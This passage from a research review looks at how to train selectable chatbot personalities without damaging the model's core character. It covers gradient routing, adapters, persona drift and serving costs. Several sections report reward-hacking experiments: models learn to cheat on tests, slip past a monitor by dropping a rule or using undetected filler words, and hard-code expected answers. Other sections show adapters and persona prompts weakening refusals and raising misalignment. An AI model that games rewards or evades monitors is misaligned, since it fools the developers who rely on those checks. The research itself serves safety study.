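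Without a safeguard, the model learned to substitute the test in most replies, and two of the three runs collapsed. A reward penalty stopped the substitution, but in about 26% of replies the model then removed the rule about reusing numbers. Changing the size of the penalty made little difference. A developer relying on the monitor would have thought this model was honest.

With GRAFT, the model substituted the test in up to 38% of replies while both adapters were on. Deleting the FORGET adapter brought all cheating down to 1.6%. On a version of the game that doesn't allow cheating, the model solved about 16 percentage points more problems than it had at the start. (One of the paper's tables gives a larger gain, from 60.2% to 79.2%.)

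Ward and colleagues also tested a version without routing, training both adapters on every reply and then deleting one. It solved as many problems as GRAFT but still cheated in about 22% of replies, much less than with no safeguard. Bringing cheating close to zero required routing as well as deleting an adapter.

Inoculation prompting reduced cheating but did not eliminate it, and the trained model solved fewer problems than with GRAFT. The same was true of preventative steering, which adds an activation vector for cheating during training and removes it afterwards. Training only in the anchor environment, a set of LeetCode programming problems, taught the model no cheating but improved its Countdown performance only slightly. The ranking depends on the environment, since inoculation prompting matched GRAFT on both cheating and problems solved when only half the prompts allowed cheating.

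The experiment doesn't show that GRAFT can remove a trick the monitor misses, because the undetected tricks never became common. The model was already earning full reward from the detected trick, so training gave it little incentive to find others.

The FORGET adapter also learned more than the one trick. On LeetCode problems with an editable test, the model cheated 39.6% of the time with both adapters on. It mostly did this by writing the expected answers into its solution, a method it couldn't have learned from Countdown. Deleting the FORGET adapter reduced the cheating rate to 9.9%, close to the original model's 11.5%. A personality module might likewise change behaviour that its reward didn't measure.

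### Results on smaller and larger models

Six toy tasks with SmolLM2-135M, a very small model, did include undetected cheating. One task asked simple factual questions and gave a bonus for filler words such as "actually" and "indeed", but the monitor missed "indeed". When flagged replies were penalized, the model consistently used "indeed", which is close to a verbal tic like ChatGPT's goblins. Across the six tasks, GRAFT left less cheating than any other method, including discarding flagged replies, but models trained with it often did worse at the task itself than models trained with the penalty.

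Ward and colleagues had no separate anchor environment for these tasks. They ran the RETAIN adapter alone on the same task and penalised flagged replies. Without this step, performance fell to nearly zero on two tasks and below the original model's on a third. In Countdown, leaving out the anchor made no significant difference.

GRAFT still worked fairly well on many tasks when the monitor flagged only a tenth of the cheating it could recognise. But it can fail if the flagged and unflagged behaviour have too little in common. In an addition task, the final model cheated about 60% of the time when the filler words the monitor could detect were swapped with those it couldn't. GRAFT also failed on a version of a sorting task in which the model learned to copy the list back unsorted every time. This left no correct replies to reward, so the RETAIN adapter could not learn to sort.

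The largest test used Qwen3-32B, fine-tuned on recorded attempts at coding tasks. Half of the attempts involved cheating, and only a fifth of those were labeled. When prompted to cheat on 99 new tasks, the GRAFT-trained model never did. The original model and one trained only on honest attempts each cheated on about 30% of the tasks, and a model trained using GRAFT without routing cheated on about 80%.

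Without that prompt, the comparison was inconclusive. Models trained with most of the methods cheated on fewer than about 5% of tasks. These methods included inoculation prompting, reversing the updates from labelled examples, and training the FORGET adapter first, then freezing it. The model trained with GRAFT without routing also solved more tasks honestly than the one trained with GRAFT. Each method had only one training run.

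### A module for each personality

No published experiment appears to have used gradient routing to separate selectable personalities. The prompts in the toy task persona_qa ask for either a direct answer or a kind and excited one, but the FORGET adapter learns from replies flagged for flattery under both prompts, so it doesn't separate the two personalities. *Your Language Model Secretly Contains Personality Subnetworks* (2026) describes masks that select a different subset of a model's existing weights for each persona, but these masks don't control which weights training can change.

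The following design is therefore an inference from work on other problems. The developer would add one module per personality and run two kinds of training side by side:

- Requests with a personality's system prompt run through the shared weights and that personality's module, and the reward updates only the module.
- General requests run with every module off, and their reward updates only the shared weights.

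The developer would keep the modules, unlike GRAFT's FORGET adapter, and the server would switch one on when a user selected its personality.

Labelling would be much easier than in GRAFT, where a monitor has to recognise cheating from the reply. Here the developer adds the personality prompt, so they know which replies were written under it. The label is not quite perfect, because users sometimes ask the default character to be playful, and old replies may have lost their prompts.

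But the prompt identifies only the personality, not its faults, so Nerdy's users would still see goblins, as they would with a separate adapter. To protect them too, the developer could add a second, disposable module and use a word search as the monitor. Replies that mentioned creatures would update only the disposable module, and other Nerdy replies would update both modules. Absorption might also capture mentions of creatures missing from the search list, though the failure on the addition task shows that it might not.

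### Skills in the wrong module

Like separate adapters, this strict design would keep any useful skill learned under a personality prompt inside that personality's module. GRAFT has a related problem. Its unflagged replies update both adapters, so deleting one can remove part of a useful skill. Suppose a model solves half its problems before training, and each trained adapter adds 1 to its log-odds of success. The model will solve 88% with both adapters but only 73% after the developer deletes one.

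Since updates in reinforcement learning are proportional to the advantage, a developer could instead split the reward, using the style score to update the module and the correctness score to update the shared weights. However, when a correct reply happened to mention goblins, the correctness score would also train the shared weights to mention them. These effects should roughly cancel out over many replies, unless correct replies mention goblins more often than wrong ones do.

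*Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence on this trade-off. Its method, gradient-routed auxiliary modules (GRAM), trains a model from scratch with a shared core and a module for each specialist subject, such as virology. The developer keeps the modules and switches them on when needed, as with a personality menu.

One experiment on children's stories varied how often examples from four special topics also updated the core. The scores below show how much of an ordinary model's training run is needed to reach the same performance, so a score of 1 matches a model trained normally on everything.

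| Special examples that also update the core | General stories | Special topics, module on | Special topics, module off |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.90 | 0.88 | 0.69 |
| All | 0.97 | 1.04 | 0.89 |

Letting every example update the core raised all three scores. Higher is better for the first two, but the third should stay low, so the modules confined the special topics less well. For personalities, the equivalent would be a more capable default character that also had more of each personality's habits. Roland and colleagues recommend letting 30% to 50% of special examples update the core. That could be too many for a verbal tic, since people would notice even a small leak in a widely used product.

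The core also has to work with and without a module. When no module was ever on during general training, the core scored 0.98 alone but only 0.87 with a module on. Switching on a random module for 40% to 80% of general examples brought both scores to about 0.93. Switching one on for every example made the core depend on the modules, and its score without one fell to 0.79. For a chat assistant, general training with the modules off would suit the default character best. The personalities might need less general training with modules on than GRAM's modules did, because their own training would already include ordinary requests.

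The mask also has to be applied at the right point, because developers often add up the updates from several small batches before changing any weights, which can mix general updates into a module. In a 200-million-parameter GRAM model, keeping general updates separate raised the score on special subjects from 0.75 to 1.11.

### Training an adapter afterwards

A simpler alternative is to finish training the shared model, freeze it, and then train an adapter for each personality. This would protect the default character at least as well as gradient routing under the strict design. If personality examples never update the shared weights and general examples never use the modules, the shared weights end up the same as if the personalities didn't exist.

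Roland and colleagues compared the two approaches on real specialist subjects, using an 800-million-parameter model. With complete labels, GRAM and LoRA adapters trained afterwards performed about equally well at keeping knowledge of a subject when its module was on and removing it when the module was off. The two methods also performed similarly in models of up to 5 billion parameters.

GRAM did better than LoRA when half the training data had no labels. With the modules off, it scored 0.60 on the special subjects, compared with 0.85 for LoRA (lower means better removal). LoRA treated unlabelled examples as general ones, so the shared model learned the special subjects from them. GRAM trained on them with every module on and let them update all the parameters, and much of what was learned from them seems to have ended up in the relevant modules.

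This might help with the feedback loop that OpenAI describes. If old Nerdy replies had lost their system prompts, a module already trained on labelled Nerdy replies could still absorb some of their habits. But it could also absorb useful traits from other unlabelled replies, such as the default character's own sense of humour. Developers can avoid this risk by recording the personality with every reply.

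GRAM's modules also combined better than LoRA adapters did. Performance on virology held steady when all four modules were on, but adding several LoRA adapters together generally worsened performance on each subject. This could matter if users could combine modules, such as a warm one and a concise one, but not if they choose one personality at a time.

The choice of adapter may matter too. Ward and colleagues found that LoRA separated behaviours less well than added neurons. They suggest that two LoRA adapters on the same weight matrix tend to learn the same thing from any example that updates both. Roland and colleagues found little difference between LoRA and added neurons in a 100-million-parameter model. In the strict design, no example updates two modules, so ordinary LoRA should be adequate.

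Routing could still be worthwhile if general training continues indefinitely. An adapter trained on a frozen model may need retraining after each update to that model, whereas a module trained alongside the shared weights can adjust as they change. For a finished model with selectable personalities and reliable labels, training adapters afterwards is better because it protects the default character equally well and less can go wrong.

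Routing during a chat model's later training is also largely untested. Roland and colleagues don't know whether instruction tuning or reinforcement learning from human feedback would strengthen or weaken the separation that GRAM creates in pretraining. In July 2026, they described the work as preliminary and said that Anthropic had not used it in its production models.

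## Keeping one core character across personalities

Adapters and routed modules keep a personality's training from affecting people who never chose a personality. The core character should also stay the same for people who did choose one, but an adapter can make the model's replies to them less honest even though the base model hasn't changed.

How often personality training changes the core character depends on whether the model can change its manner without changing its values. If training could add sarcasm and nothing else, every adapter would inherit the core character from the frozen weights. Most of the evidence suggests that manner and values are partly linked.

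### What the developers' rules hold fixed

OpenAI's Model Spec sets out its rules for model behaviour and ranks instructions by authority. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026) give the order, adopted in September 2025, as root, system, developer, user and guideline. Nothing in a conversation can override a root rule. In the April 2025 version, OpenAI (2025) explained that context alone can override a guideline, so a user who asks the model to play a realistic pirate has implicitly allowed swearing. User-level defaults change only on explicit request.

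According to OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec*, users and developers can override most of the Model Spec. A Cynical personality can therefore drop the usual politeness. But if its prompt only describes a tone, it shouldn't change defaults that need an explicit request, and no prompt should change the root-level rules. A root-level section that OpenAI added in October 2025 matters particularly for warm personalities. It discourages language that could contribute to a user's isolation or emotional reliance on the assistant, even if the user sees the assistant as a companion.

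*Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) announced a set of tests for how well OpenAI's models follow its Model Spec. Running such tests under every personality, as well as the default, would directly check whether the core character stays the same.

Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), in *The Persona Selection Model*, describe Anthropic's constitution for its assistant, Claude, as partly an attempt to create a new archetype of an AI assistant, which later training draws out. They note that some desirable traits, such as being comfortable with modification or shutdown, are rare in fiction, so a model has few examples to learn them from. An archetype, unlike a ranking that settles conflicts between instructions, has to work as a character, so it matters whether the model treats a playful reply and a serious one as coming from the same character.

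### The assistant axis

Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, looked for the default character in the activations of three open-weight models with 27 to 70 billion parameters. They had each model play 275 roles, such as consultant, bard and ghost, and answer 240 questions under each of five prompts per role. They averaged the activations over each reply and compared them with those of the model acting normally:

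assistant axis = average activation as the default assistant − average over the roles it fully played

The direction along which the roles differed most from each other, calculated without the default assistant, was close to the assistant axis in all three models. So the main difference between roles is how much they resemble the assistant. The default assistant is about 3% of the way in from one end of the roles' range on this direction, but well inside the range on the next nine directions of greatest difference.

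Lu and colleagues repeated the exercise with 240 traits. For Qwen 3 32B, the traits least like the default included flippant, nonchalant, irreverent and goofy. For Llama 3.3 70B, they included sarcastic, edgy and flippant. These are close to the traits of a Cynical or Quirky personality. Llama's default was most similar to traits such as patient, diplomatic and supportive, so a Professional or Friendly personality probably requires a much smaller shift from the default.

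Moving away from the default also makes the model more likely to comply with harmful requests. In one experiment, the model first answered a harmless question in a role, and the user then made a harmful request. The further the first reply was from the assistant end, the more often the model complied, with correlations between 0.39 and 0.52. Replies near the assistant end very rarely led to harmful ones. But distance explains only 15% to 27% of the variation, and the role itself also matters. An angel and a demon are about equally far from the assistant, yet the demon complied more often.

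This is a problem for developers because Zhao and colleagues found that habits trained under a prompt far from the default tend to spread less. A distinctive personality may therefore spread fewer of its habits to the rest of the model but keep the core character less reliably. The two groups measured distance from the default differently, so the conflict may be smaller than it looks. Still, a developer who chooses a prompt to contain a personality's habits should also test the model's refusals under that prompt.

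A model can also move along the axis during a conversation. Lu and colleagues simulated 100 conversations of up to 15 turns on each of four subjects. The models stayed close to the default when helping with code or writing, and moved away from it when the user discussed emotional problems or asked about the nature of AI. The user's latest message accounted for 53% to 77% of the variation in the model's position. A friendly personality could drift more than a terse one because it encourages people to talk about their feelings.

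To limit drift, Lu and colleagues propose activation capping, which changes the activation *h* at several layers:

*h* ← *h* − *v* × min(*h* · *v* − τ, 0)

Here *v* is the assistant axis, scaled to length 1, and τ is the lowest position allowed along it. If *h* · *v* is 2 and τ is 5, the formula adds 3*v*, which raises the position to 5. If *h* · *v* is already 6, nothing changes. With the best settings for Qwen and Llama, capping cut harmful replies by nearly 60% on prompts that assign a harmful persona, without lowering overall performance on four ability tests.

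Lu and colleagues set τ at about the default assistant's usual position. Capping at that level would make a sarcastic personality less sarcastic, because sarcasm lies in the direction that capping opposes. A developer could set a lower τ for each personality, but that would weaken the protection.

### The persona selection model

Marks and colleagues propose a broader account of the default character, called the persona selection model. On this account, a language model first learns to simulate many characters from the text it reads, including real people, fictional characters, and AI systems. Later training refines one of them, the Assistant, and users mostly interact with that character. The assistant axis supports this account because a similar direction exists in models without assistant training, where it promotes helpful human types such as consultants. The two papers are not fully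 independent, because Lindsey is an author of both.

According to the persona selection model, training on a reply makes the Assistant more like the sort of character who would give that reply to that request. A developer can therefore predict how the training will generalise by asking what that character would be like. For example, a developer might train a model to keep its system prompt secret by saying that it doesn't know what the prompt is. Marks and colleagues expect this to make the Assistant more willing to lie in general, whereas training it to say that it can't share the prompt should not. By the same reasoning, rewarding a friendly personality for praising bad work could teach it insincerity as well as warmth.

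What the model learns from a reply also depends on whether the prompt asked for that behavior. Marks and colleagues compare inoculation prompting to a school play, where a child praised for playing a bully learns to act rather than to bully. A sarcastic reply to a prompt that asks for sarcasm mainly shows that the Assistant follows instructions, while the same reply without that request suggests that the Assistant is sarcastic and has other traits that tend to go with sarcasm in people. Including a personality prompt during training should therefore partly protect the core character.

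Marks and colleagues are unsure how complete their account is. The model might have goals of its own beyond those of the character it plays, or it might be more like a simulator with no goals. They also note that researchers may find features reused from earlier training easier to interpret than new ones, which would make the evidence for their account look stronger than it is.

### When training a manner changes values

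*Side Effects of Character Training*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, provides the most direct evidence on selectable styles. It tested Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with adapters for 11 of the characters that Maiya and colleagues defined, including humour, sarcasm, sycophancy, loving, goodness and misalignment. Each adapter was meant to instil one character, and the study scored it on all 11.

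The scores come from a method called *EigenBench* (2025). Two models answer the same moral dilemma, and a third judges which answer fits a constitution better, without knowing who wrote them. A judge's opinion counts for more if its own answers do well. The result is a share of trust *t* for each of the *N* models, converted to a scale like the one used for chess ratings:

Elo = 1500 + 400 × log₁₀(*N* × *t*)

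Training on a constitution raised the model's score on that constitution by an average of 156 points, which means it received about 2.5 times as much trust as the original model. The score rose by 241 for sycophancy and 226 for humour, but by only 15 for goodness, probably because the original model had already been trained extensively to be good.

The adapters also had unwanted effects on other traits. All ten adapters other than the goodness one lowered the goodness score, including the loving one. The criteria for goodness include honesty and disagreeing with unethical views, so this score is the closest of the 11 to a measure of the core character. The sarcasm adapter also raised the misalignment score by 140 points, while the adapter trained to be misaligned raised it by 115.

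The study then put each constitution in the original model's prompt without training on it. Prompts produced the requested trait less reliably. Training on a mathematical constitution raised the mathematical score by 223 points, while prompting with it lowered the score by 26. Prompts had slightly stronger side effects overall, but not on the traits that matter most here. Several prompts raised the goodness score, and prompted sarcasm was not linked to misalignment. Even the misalignment prompt raised the goodness score, because the model refused to follow it.

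This difference fits the persona selection model. Maiya and colleagues' method trains the model on in-character replies without showing it the constitution, so the sarcasm should become part of the Assistant, whereas a model with a constitution in its prompt is playing a role. Some of the result may also have a simpler explanation. A sarcastic "yes" to an unethical proposal can look like agreement, and the judges may have recognised the prompted model's sarcasm more easily because it was more exaggerated.

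In another test, the study combined three adapters with three prompts and calculated how much of the variation in scores the adapters and the prompts each accounted for. This calculation ignores any interaction between adapter and prompt.

| Trait scored | Due to the adapter | Due to the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Misalignment | 42.6% | 57.4% |
| Sarcasm | 71.2% | 28.8% |
| Loving | 95.2% | 4.8% |

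Prompts barely changed the loving scores, while a loving prompt removed most of the misaligned and sarcastic traits that training had added. This is encouraging for safety, though all the results come from one small model. The method also assumes that models with more of a trait are better judges of it, which is doubtful for misalignment.

Character training doesn't always weaken the core. *Context Awareness* describes an experiment that took models trained on 11 personas and fine-tuned them further on harmful data. On Qwen 2.5 7B, every persona, even those unrelated to safety, reduced the rate of critically misaligned replies. The pattern was similar on Llama 3.1 8B, except that sarcasm made the model far more vulnerable. The paper suggests that persona training generally helped because the models had practised reflecting on what kind of reply a situation calls for. Sarcasm caused problems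 in both studies, so offering it as a selectable personality requires particular care.

A change in a model's values can also change its manner. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* includes a personality test of a model that had learned unsafe behaviour tied to an invented word. With the word in the system prompt, the model scored lower on agreeableness and conscientiousness and higher on extraversion and neuroticism. Its scores for narcissism, psychopathy and Machiavellianism rose almost to the top of the scale.

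Separating traits mathematically doesn't stop them from affecting each other. *Do Personality Traits Interfere?* (2026) tested steering vectors for five personality traits on two models of about 8 billion parameters. Steering one trait consistently changed the others, even after the researchers had made the vectors perpendicular. Another steering method, *PERSONA* (2026), almost matched fine-tuning on a personality test (9.60 against 9.61). The models' safety training made openly harmful traits harder to bring out, but steering could still bring out some risky ones. A slightly careless personality is probably a bigger concern for developers than a cruel one, which is easy to notice.

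### Ten adapters for five traits

*Persona Cartography* (Baines, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues, 2026) gives the fullest account of how adapters for ordinary traits affect safety. The researchers used the Big Five, a standard set of human personality traits: openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism. For each trait, they trained one adapter to amplify it and one to suppress it. They also trained a control adapter, with a constitution telling the model not to vary on any of the five.

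They followed Maiya and colleagues' method. Their main change was to have the teacher write the rejected reply in each training pair as well as the preferred one, which made the adapters more specific to their traits.

A developer can scale the weight changes from several adapters and add them together:

*W*′ = *W* + *s*₁Δ*W*₁ + *s*₂Δ*W*₂ + …

Setting *s* to 0.5 applies half of an adapter's change, and setting it to −1 applies the opposite change. This scaling worked well in six models of 4 to 32 billion parameters. Each trait mostly rose or fell in step with its scale, and inverting an adapter that amplified a trait suppressed that trait. When Baines and colleagues combined an adapter for low conscientiousness with one for high extraversion, both traits stayed close to the levels each adapter had produced alone. The effects on the other three traits were harder to predict.

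With five adapters on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, performance on a knowledge test mostly held up until the adapters' combined scale reached about 2. Larger models tolerated higher combined scales.

The adapters also changed how the model handled harmful requests, although their constitutions described only personality. Lowering agreeableness made Llama comply with harmful requests more often. The definition of agreeableness included altruism, which may explain why lowering it made the model more compliant rather than less. A developer who wants a blunt or cynical personality might lower this same trait. It would be safer to reward frankness specifically and leave the model's concern for other people unchanged.

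Raising agreeableness made the model comply with fewer harmful requests under adversarial prompts, but it also refused more harmless ones. Adding the conscientiousness amplifier gave a better balance, reducing harmful compliance with few extra refusals. Combining adapters can therefore strengthen the core character as well as weaken it. Baines and colleagues also reproduced an earlier finding that Gemma-3-27B shows growing frustration when it can't solve a problem, and the neuroticism adapters raised or lowered that frustration as expected.

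The control adapter produced the most troubling result for anyone hoping to train manner alone. It should have left the model's personality unchanged, but it altered how often Llama wrongly apologised after a user disputed a correct answer, almost as much as the agreeableness amplifier did. Something in the training process changed the model regardless of the trait. Baines and colleagues suspect that the instruction not to vary was the cause, but they can't rule out the rest of the procedure.

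A later experiment supports the same conclusion. The researchers looked for patterns in 2,500 conversations with Llama, rather than starting from human traits, and found four: tone, initiative, didacticism and epistemic caution. They then trained one adapter to raise initiative and another to lower it, and both reduced epistemic caution. Caution about what one knows is much closer to honesty than to style, so a developer could damage the core character by adjusting how readily the assistant takes the lead, in either direction.

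Baines and colleagues also compared how well a system prompt, activation capping and an adapter kept Llama's openness low over 15 turns. The prompt worked at first, but openness drifted back to its original level. Capping and the adapter kept it low throughout, and replies were slightly more coherent with the adapter. The test was small, with 20 conversations per setting, and the researchers had not adjusted the three methods to start at equal strength. The result still agrees with Maiya and colleagues' finding that models drop prompted personas more easily than trained ones.

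### One set of weights or several

All the personalities share the same weights, so they also share safety training, and when the developer corrects a fault, the correction has a good chance of reaching all of them. General improvements spread in the same way, but so do tics and any damage to values. If rewarding sarcasm made the model less honest, the dishonesty could also affect people who had chosen Professional.

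With separate adapters, damage from a personality's training affects only the people who chose that personality, but it is also easier to miss. The Nerdy personality produced only 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses. If a personality used that rarely had its own adapter and became more willing to give harmful advice, tests of the default model would not detect the change, and overall complaint rates might hardly change.

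More adapters also mean more chances for something to go wrong. If each of the six alternatives on ChatGPT's menu had an independent 10% chance of drifting from the core in a way that its tests missed, the chance that at least one had done so would be 1 − 0.9⁶, or 47%. Shared weights would not remove these risks, but far more testers and users would encounter a fault that spread to the default.

Developers have good reason to offer only a few styles and build them with prompts alone. A prompt leaves the trained core unchanged, and in the ICML study, prompting harmed goodness less than training did. OpenAI sometimes adjusts even its default personality this way, as in January 2026, when it made GPT-5.2 Instant more conversational with what it called a personality system prompt update. Prompts lose influence over long conversations, but when a style prompt does, the model returns to its default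 character, which is the safest way for a personality to fail.

Prompts also carry risks. Expert personas can reduce accuracy, and a prompt that assigns a harmful persona can override a model's limits. In Lu and colleagues' tests, such prompts produced harmful replies 65% to 89% of the time, versus at most 4.5% for the same questions without them. A developer's style prompts would be very different, but they rely on the same ability of the model to take on a character.

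Deep training makes the most sense when people use a personality for months and rely on it to behave consistently, because a trained manner survives long conversations and attempts to break it. Training can also make good values durable, as the loving adapter's resistance to prompts shows. But it makes mistakes equally durable, and a style prompt added later may not correct them. The extra durability is hardly worth that risk for a choice between brief and chatty replies.

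### Putting the core into every personality

A developer who trains separate personalities could train the same core into each of them. Each adapter's constitution would have one part describing that personality's manner and another, identical for all, covering honesty and limits. Nobody appears to have tested this on a set of selectable personalities, but existing methods could be adapted to it.

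Baines and colleagues' change to the training pairs would help here. In some pairs, the teacher would write two equally honest replies, one sarcastic and one plain, and the model would learn to prefer the sarcastic one. In others, both replies would be sarcastic but only one would be honest, so the model would learn that sarcasm doesn't excuse dishonesty. The second kind should include cases where a personality's manner conflicts with the core character, such as when a distressed user writes to a cynical personality. Without these pairs, training might never show the model what the core character requires when it speaks in that manner.

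Writing the core into the constitution would not be enough. The control adapter's constitution included an instruction to stay the same, but the model still changed. Training on "loving" also lowered the model's goodness score, although the two traits sound compatible. The developer would have to score each finished adapter on the core part of the constitution and compare it with the base model, and ideally do the same at several points during training. In the ICML study, the loving adapter's goodness score had already fallen during the first stage.

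A prompt stating the core could run alongside each adapter as a second safeguard. The loving prompt removed misaligned traits from one adapter, which suggests that this can help, but that adapter's misalignment was unusually easy to override. Another option is to train a core adapter separately and add it to every personality, much as Baines and colleagues combined agreeableness with conscientiousness. Subtracting whatever training adds to all adapters looks less promising. Baines and colleagues found a direction in the weights that separated all ten adapters from the original model, but moving the adapters along it removed the intended traits.

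Marks and colleagues recommend giving the model better characters to draw on by adding stories about admirable AI systems to the training data, especially for traits that fiction rarely shows. One such character could be an assistant that is sarcastic in one conversation and gentle in the next, but equally honest in both. Developers could write these stories before training any personality, so that the model has an example of an assistant whose manner changes while its values stay the same.

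Every personality would share the common core adapter or set of stories, so any tic in it would spread to all of them. That risk is smaller than with ordinary shared training, as long as the developer never rewards a particular style while training the core. The stories would also need varied voices, or the model might learn their authors' favourite words along with the values.

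## Costs of training, serving and testing

Training a common core into every personality repeats the work for each one, which limits how many a developer can maintain properly. The table shows the added cost of one more personality under each approach. Methods that train shared weights still need a system prompt to select the personality, while an adapter can work without one.

| Approach | Training | Memory while serving | Speed | Retest after correcting one personality |
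|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt only | None | Cached prompt | Slightly longer input | That personality |
| Reinforcement learning on shared weights | Part of a joint run | Cached prompt | Slightly longer input | All of them |
| PPR | The same, plus rollouts under the default prompt | Cached prompt | Slightly longer input | All of them |
| Inoculation prompting | The same, with longer training prompts | Cached prompt | Slightly longer input | All of them, plus prompts that resemble the instruction |
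| Separate adapter | One small run | About 1% of the base model | Extra operations in each layer | That personality |
| Gradient routing | Part of a joint run | One module | Extra operations in each layer | All of them, if the shared weights changed |

### Training

PPR's main extra computation in reinforcement learning is generating replies under the default prompt, which the frozen copy of the model then has to process. An ordinary KL penalty also needs the frozen copy, but it uses the rollouts that training has already produced. Tran and Yu (2026) point out in *EpiLoRA* that generation takes up much of the time in this kind of training. Generation roughly doubles if the default batch is as large as the personality's batch, and increases by about 25% if it is a quarter of the size. The replay version for supervised training needs less computation because the developer samples the default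 replies once, before training starts. Nobody appears to have published timings for either version.

The frozen copy also takes memory. Two 16-bit copies of a 27-billion-parameter model need about 108 GB, more than an 80 GB GPU can hold. A developer who trains an adapter doesn't need the second copy, because the base model with the adapter turned off serves as the reference. Tran and Yu trained a 27-billion-parameter model on one 48 GB GPU by training an adapter directly on the 8-bit weights that also generate the rollouts.

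Inoculation prompting adds only a sentence or two to each training prompt, so most of the extra work is comparing candidate instructions before training. GRAFT needs a second set of rollouts, in its anchor environment.

### Memory

Chen, Ni and colleagues (2026), in *Heirloom*, study adapters that fit a phone's language model to its owner. One of their models is Qwen3-1.7B, for which a rank-16 adapter has 17.4 million parameters. At two bytes each, they take 35 MB, and the base model takes 3.4 GB. For eight personalities, the totals are

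one base and eight adapters = 3.4 + 8 × 0.035 = 3.68 GB

eight full copies = 8 × 3.4 = 27.2 GB

The adapters add only 0.28 GB, but they can take up more memory in practice. *LoRA Adapters*, the documentation for the widely used open-source server vLLM, says that the maximum rank a developer allows affects how much memory the server sets aside. If one personality needed rank 64 and the server reserved enough memory for that rank for all eight, the adapters would take up about 1.1 GB.

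Conversations usually take more memory than the adapters. For every token, the server keeps intermediate results called keys and values so it doesn't have to reprocess the whole conversation to write the next word. In Rajput (2026), *Shared-Prefix KV Reuse Across Standard LoRA Adapters*, this cache takes 940 MB for a single 8,192-token conversation on Qwen3-1.7B, as much as 27 of the adapters above.

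### Serving different personalities in one batch

A GPU has to read the model's weights from memory to produce a token, but one read can serve every request in a batch. If the developer merged each adapter into its own copy of the model, each copy could serve only one personality's users, and much of the saving from shared reads would disappear.

Servers therefore keep the adapters separate. At each layer, they multiply the whole batch by the shared weights, group the tokens by adapter, and add each group's low-rank correction. Tokens for the default character get no correction. Two research systems, Punica and S-LoRA, made this practical. Both used specialised GPU programs for the small matrix multiplications. According to Shah and Wagle, S-LoRA also managed adapters and conversation caches in one pool of memory, so a server could offer more adapters than fit on its GPU. vLLM now lets each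 request specify its adapter and runs requests for different adapters alongside requests for the base model, up to a limit the developer sets.

An adapter slows the model down, and the percentage slowdown is larger when the base model is faster. Tran and Yu measured the effect of one rank-64 adapter on Qwen3-8B, serving a single request with vLLM's default settings. The adapter increased latency by 16% with 16-bit base weights, 26% with 8-bit weights and 43% with 4-bit weights, because lower precision speeds up the base model but not the adapter's separate calculations. Their software overlaps the adapter's calculations with the base model's, which cuts the time per token by up to 24% compared with vLLM's fastest configuration.

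More adapters in a batch slow it down further. In *LoRazor* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026), increasing the number of different adapters in a batch of 256 requests from 8 to 128 raised the time per step from 21.9 to 48.8 milliseconds for Llama-3.2-3B, and from 35.7 to 80.0 for Mistral-7B. Much of the extra work is unnecessary. An adapter with Nerdy's 2.5% share of traffic would have about six requests in such a batch, but vLLM launches enough GPU blocks for all 256, and most of them exit without processing anything. Launching fewer blocks cut the adapters' part of the time by about 28% in the test with 128 adapters.

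Eight styles fall at the low end of that range. *Private LLM Inference on Consumer Blackwell GPUs* (2026) reports minimal overhead from switching among three adapters, although it compared different workloads rather than the same one with and without adapters. Any overhead also slows responses for people using the default if the server puts their requests in the same batch, since the whole batch moves forward one step at a time.

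*LoRazor* also saves time by switching adapters off partway through a reply and letting the base model finish. This increased requests served per second up to threefold over vLLM, with an average relative loss of 2.9% in task accuracy. Switching off a personality's adapter early would be risky, because accuracy on maths or medical questions doesn't measure whether a reply keeps its manner to the end.

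### Why changing the adapter invalidates the cache

An adapter can change the keys and values as well as the words the model writes. If *X* is a layer's input, the two sets of keys are

keys from the base model = *XW*

keys with an adapter on = *X*(*W* + Δ*W*)

The values change in the same way. Even a layer the adapter doesn't modify gets a different *X*, because the adapter has changed earlier layers. So when a user switches personality, the server has to process the whole conversation again before it can reply.

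For Rajput's small model, this took about half a second with 8,192 tokens of context. Someone who changes personality once during a long chat would hardly notice. The delay matters more with much longer contexts or larger models, or if a router changes the adapter on every turn.

One shortcut is to keep the old cache anyway. Rajput tried this with ordinary adapters, letting the base model process the prompt and the adapter take over at the last token. The wait for the first token fell from 486 to 30 milliseconds, not counting the base model's one-time processing of the prompt. Accuracy on grade-school maths fell from 54.4% to 49.8% with one adapter, but by only 0.8 points with a second adapter trained from a different random start. Scores for answering questions from documents fell by 6.6 points at 2,048 tokens and 4.5 at 8,192. Nobody appears to have tested whether a trained style survives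 when the cache is reused this way.

If the default character reused keys and values cached while the Nerdy adapter was on, Nerdy's training could influence the reply even though the adapter was now off. That would undermine the main advantage of adapters. vLLM prevents this by including the adapter's identity in the label it uses to look up each piece of the cache.

*ForkKV* (2026) splits the stored result for a layer into *XW*, which is large, and *XA*, which is 64 times smaller in its example. Adapters share the large part, and each keeps its own small part. But sharing is exact only where the layer's input, *X*, is the same for all of them, and their inputs differ after the first layer they change.

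### Activated LoRA

Greenewald, Lastras and colleagues (2025), in *Activated LoRA*, avoid the problem by training an adapter to affect only the tokens that come after a chosen point:

keys before the activation point = *XW*

keys from the activation point on = *X*(*W* + Δ*W*)

Until the adapter is activated, the model computes exactly what the base model would, so the adapter and the base model can reuse each other's cache for the text before activation without any approximation.

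*Efficient Multi-Adapter LLM Serving via Cross-Model KV-Cache Reuse with Activated LoRA* (Li, Greenewald and colleagues, 2025) describes a version of vLLM in which Activated LoRA adapters can reuse the base model's cache. In a test where the base model answered and an adapter then checked the answer, 84% of the adapter's input was already in the cache for prompts of 1,024 tokens, compared with none for ordinary LoRA. With prompts of 65,000 tokens, the checking step was up to 58 times faster than with ordinary LoRA.

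Personalities would gain less speed. The adapter in that test wrote only 16 tokens, so reading the prompt took most of the time, whereas a chat reply can run to hundreds of tokens. The text an activated adapter writes also has to be reprocessed before the base model or another adapter can use it. If someone has used the Quirky personality since the first message, almost the whole conversation comes after the activation point, so switching to the default means reprocessing everything except the system prompt. A server could instead run each reply through the base model as soon as it is finished, which spreads this work over the conversation.

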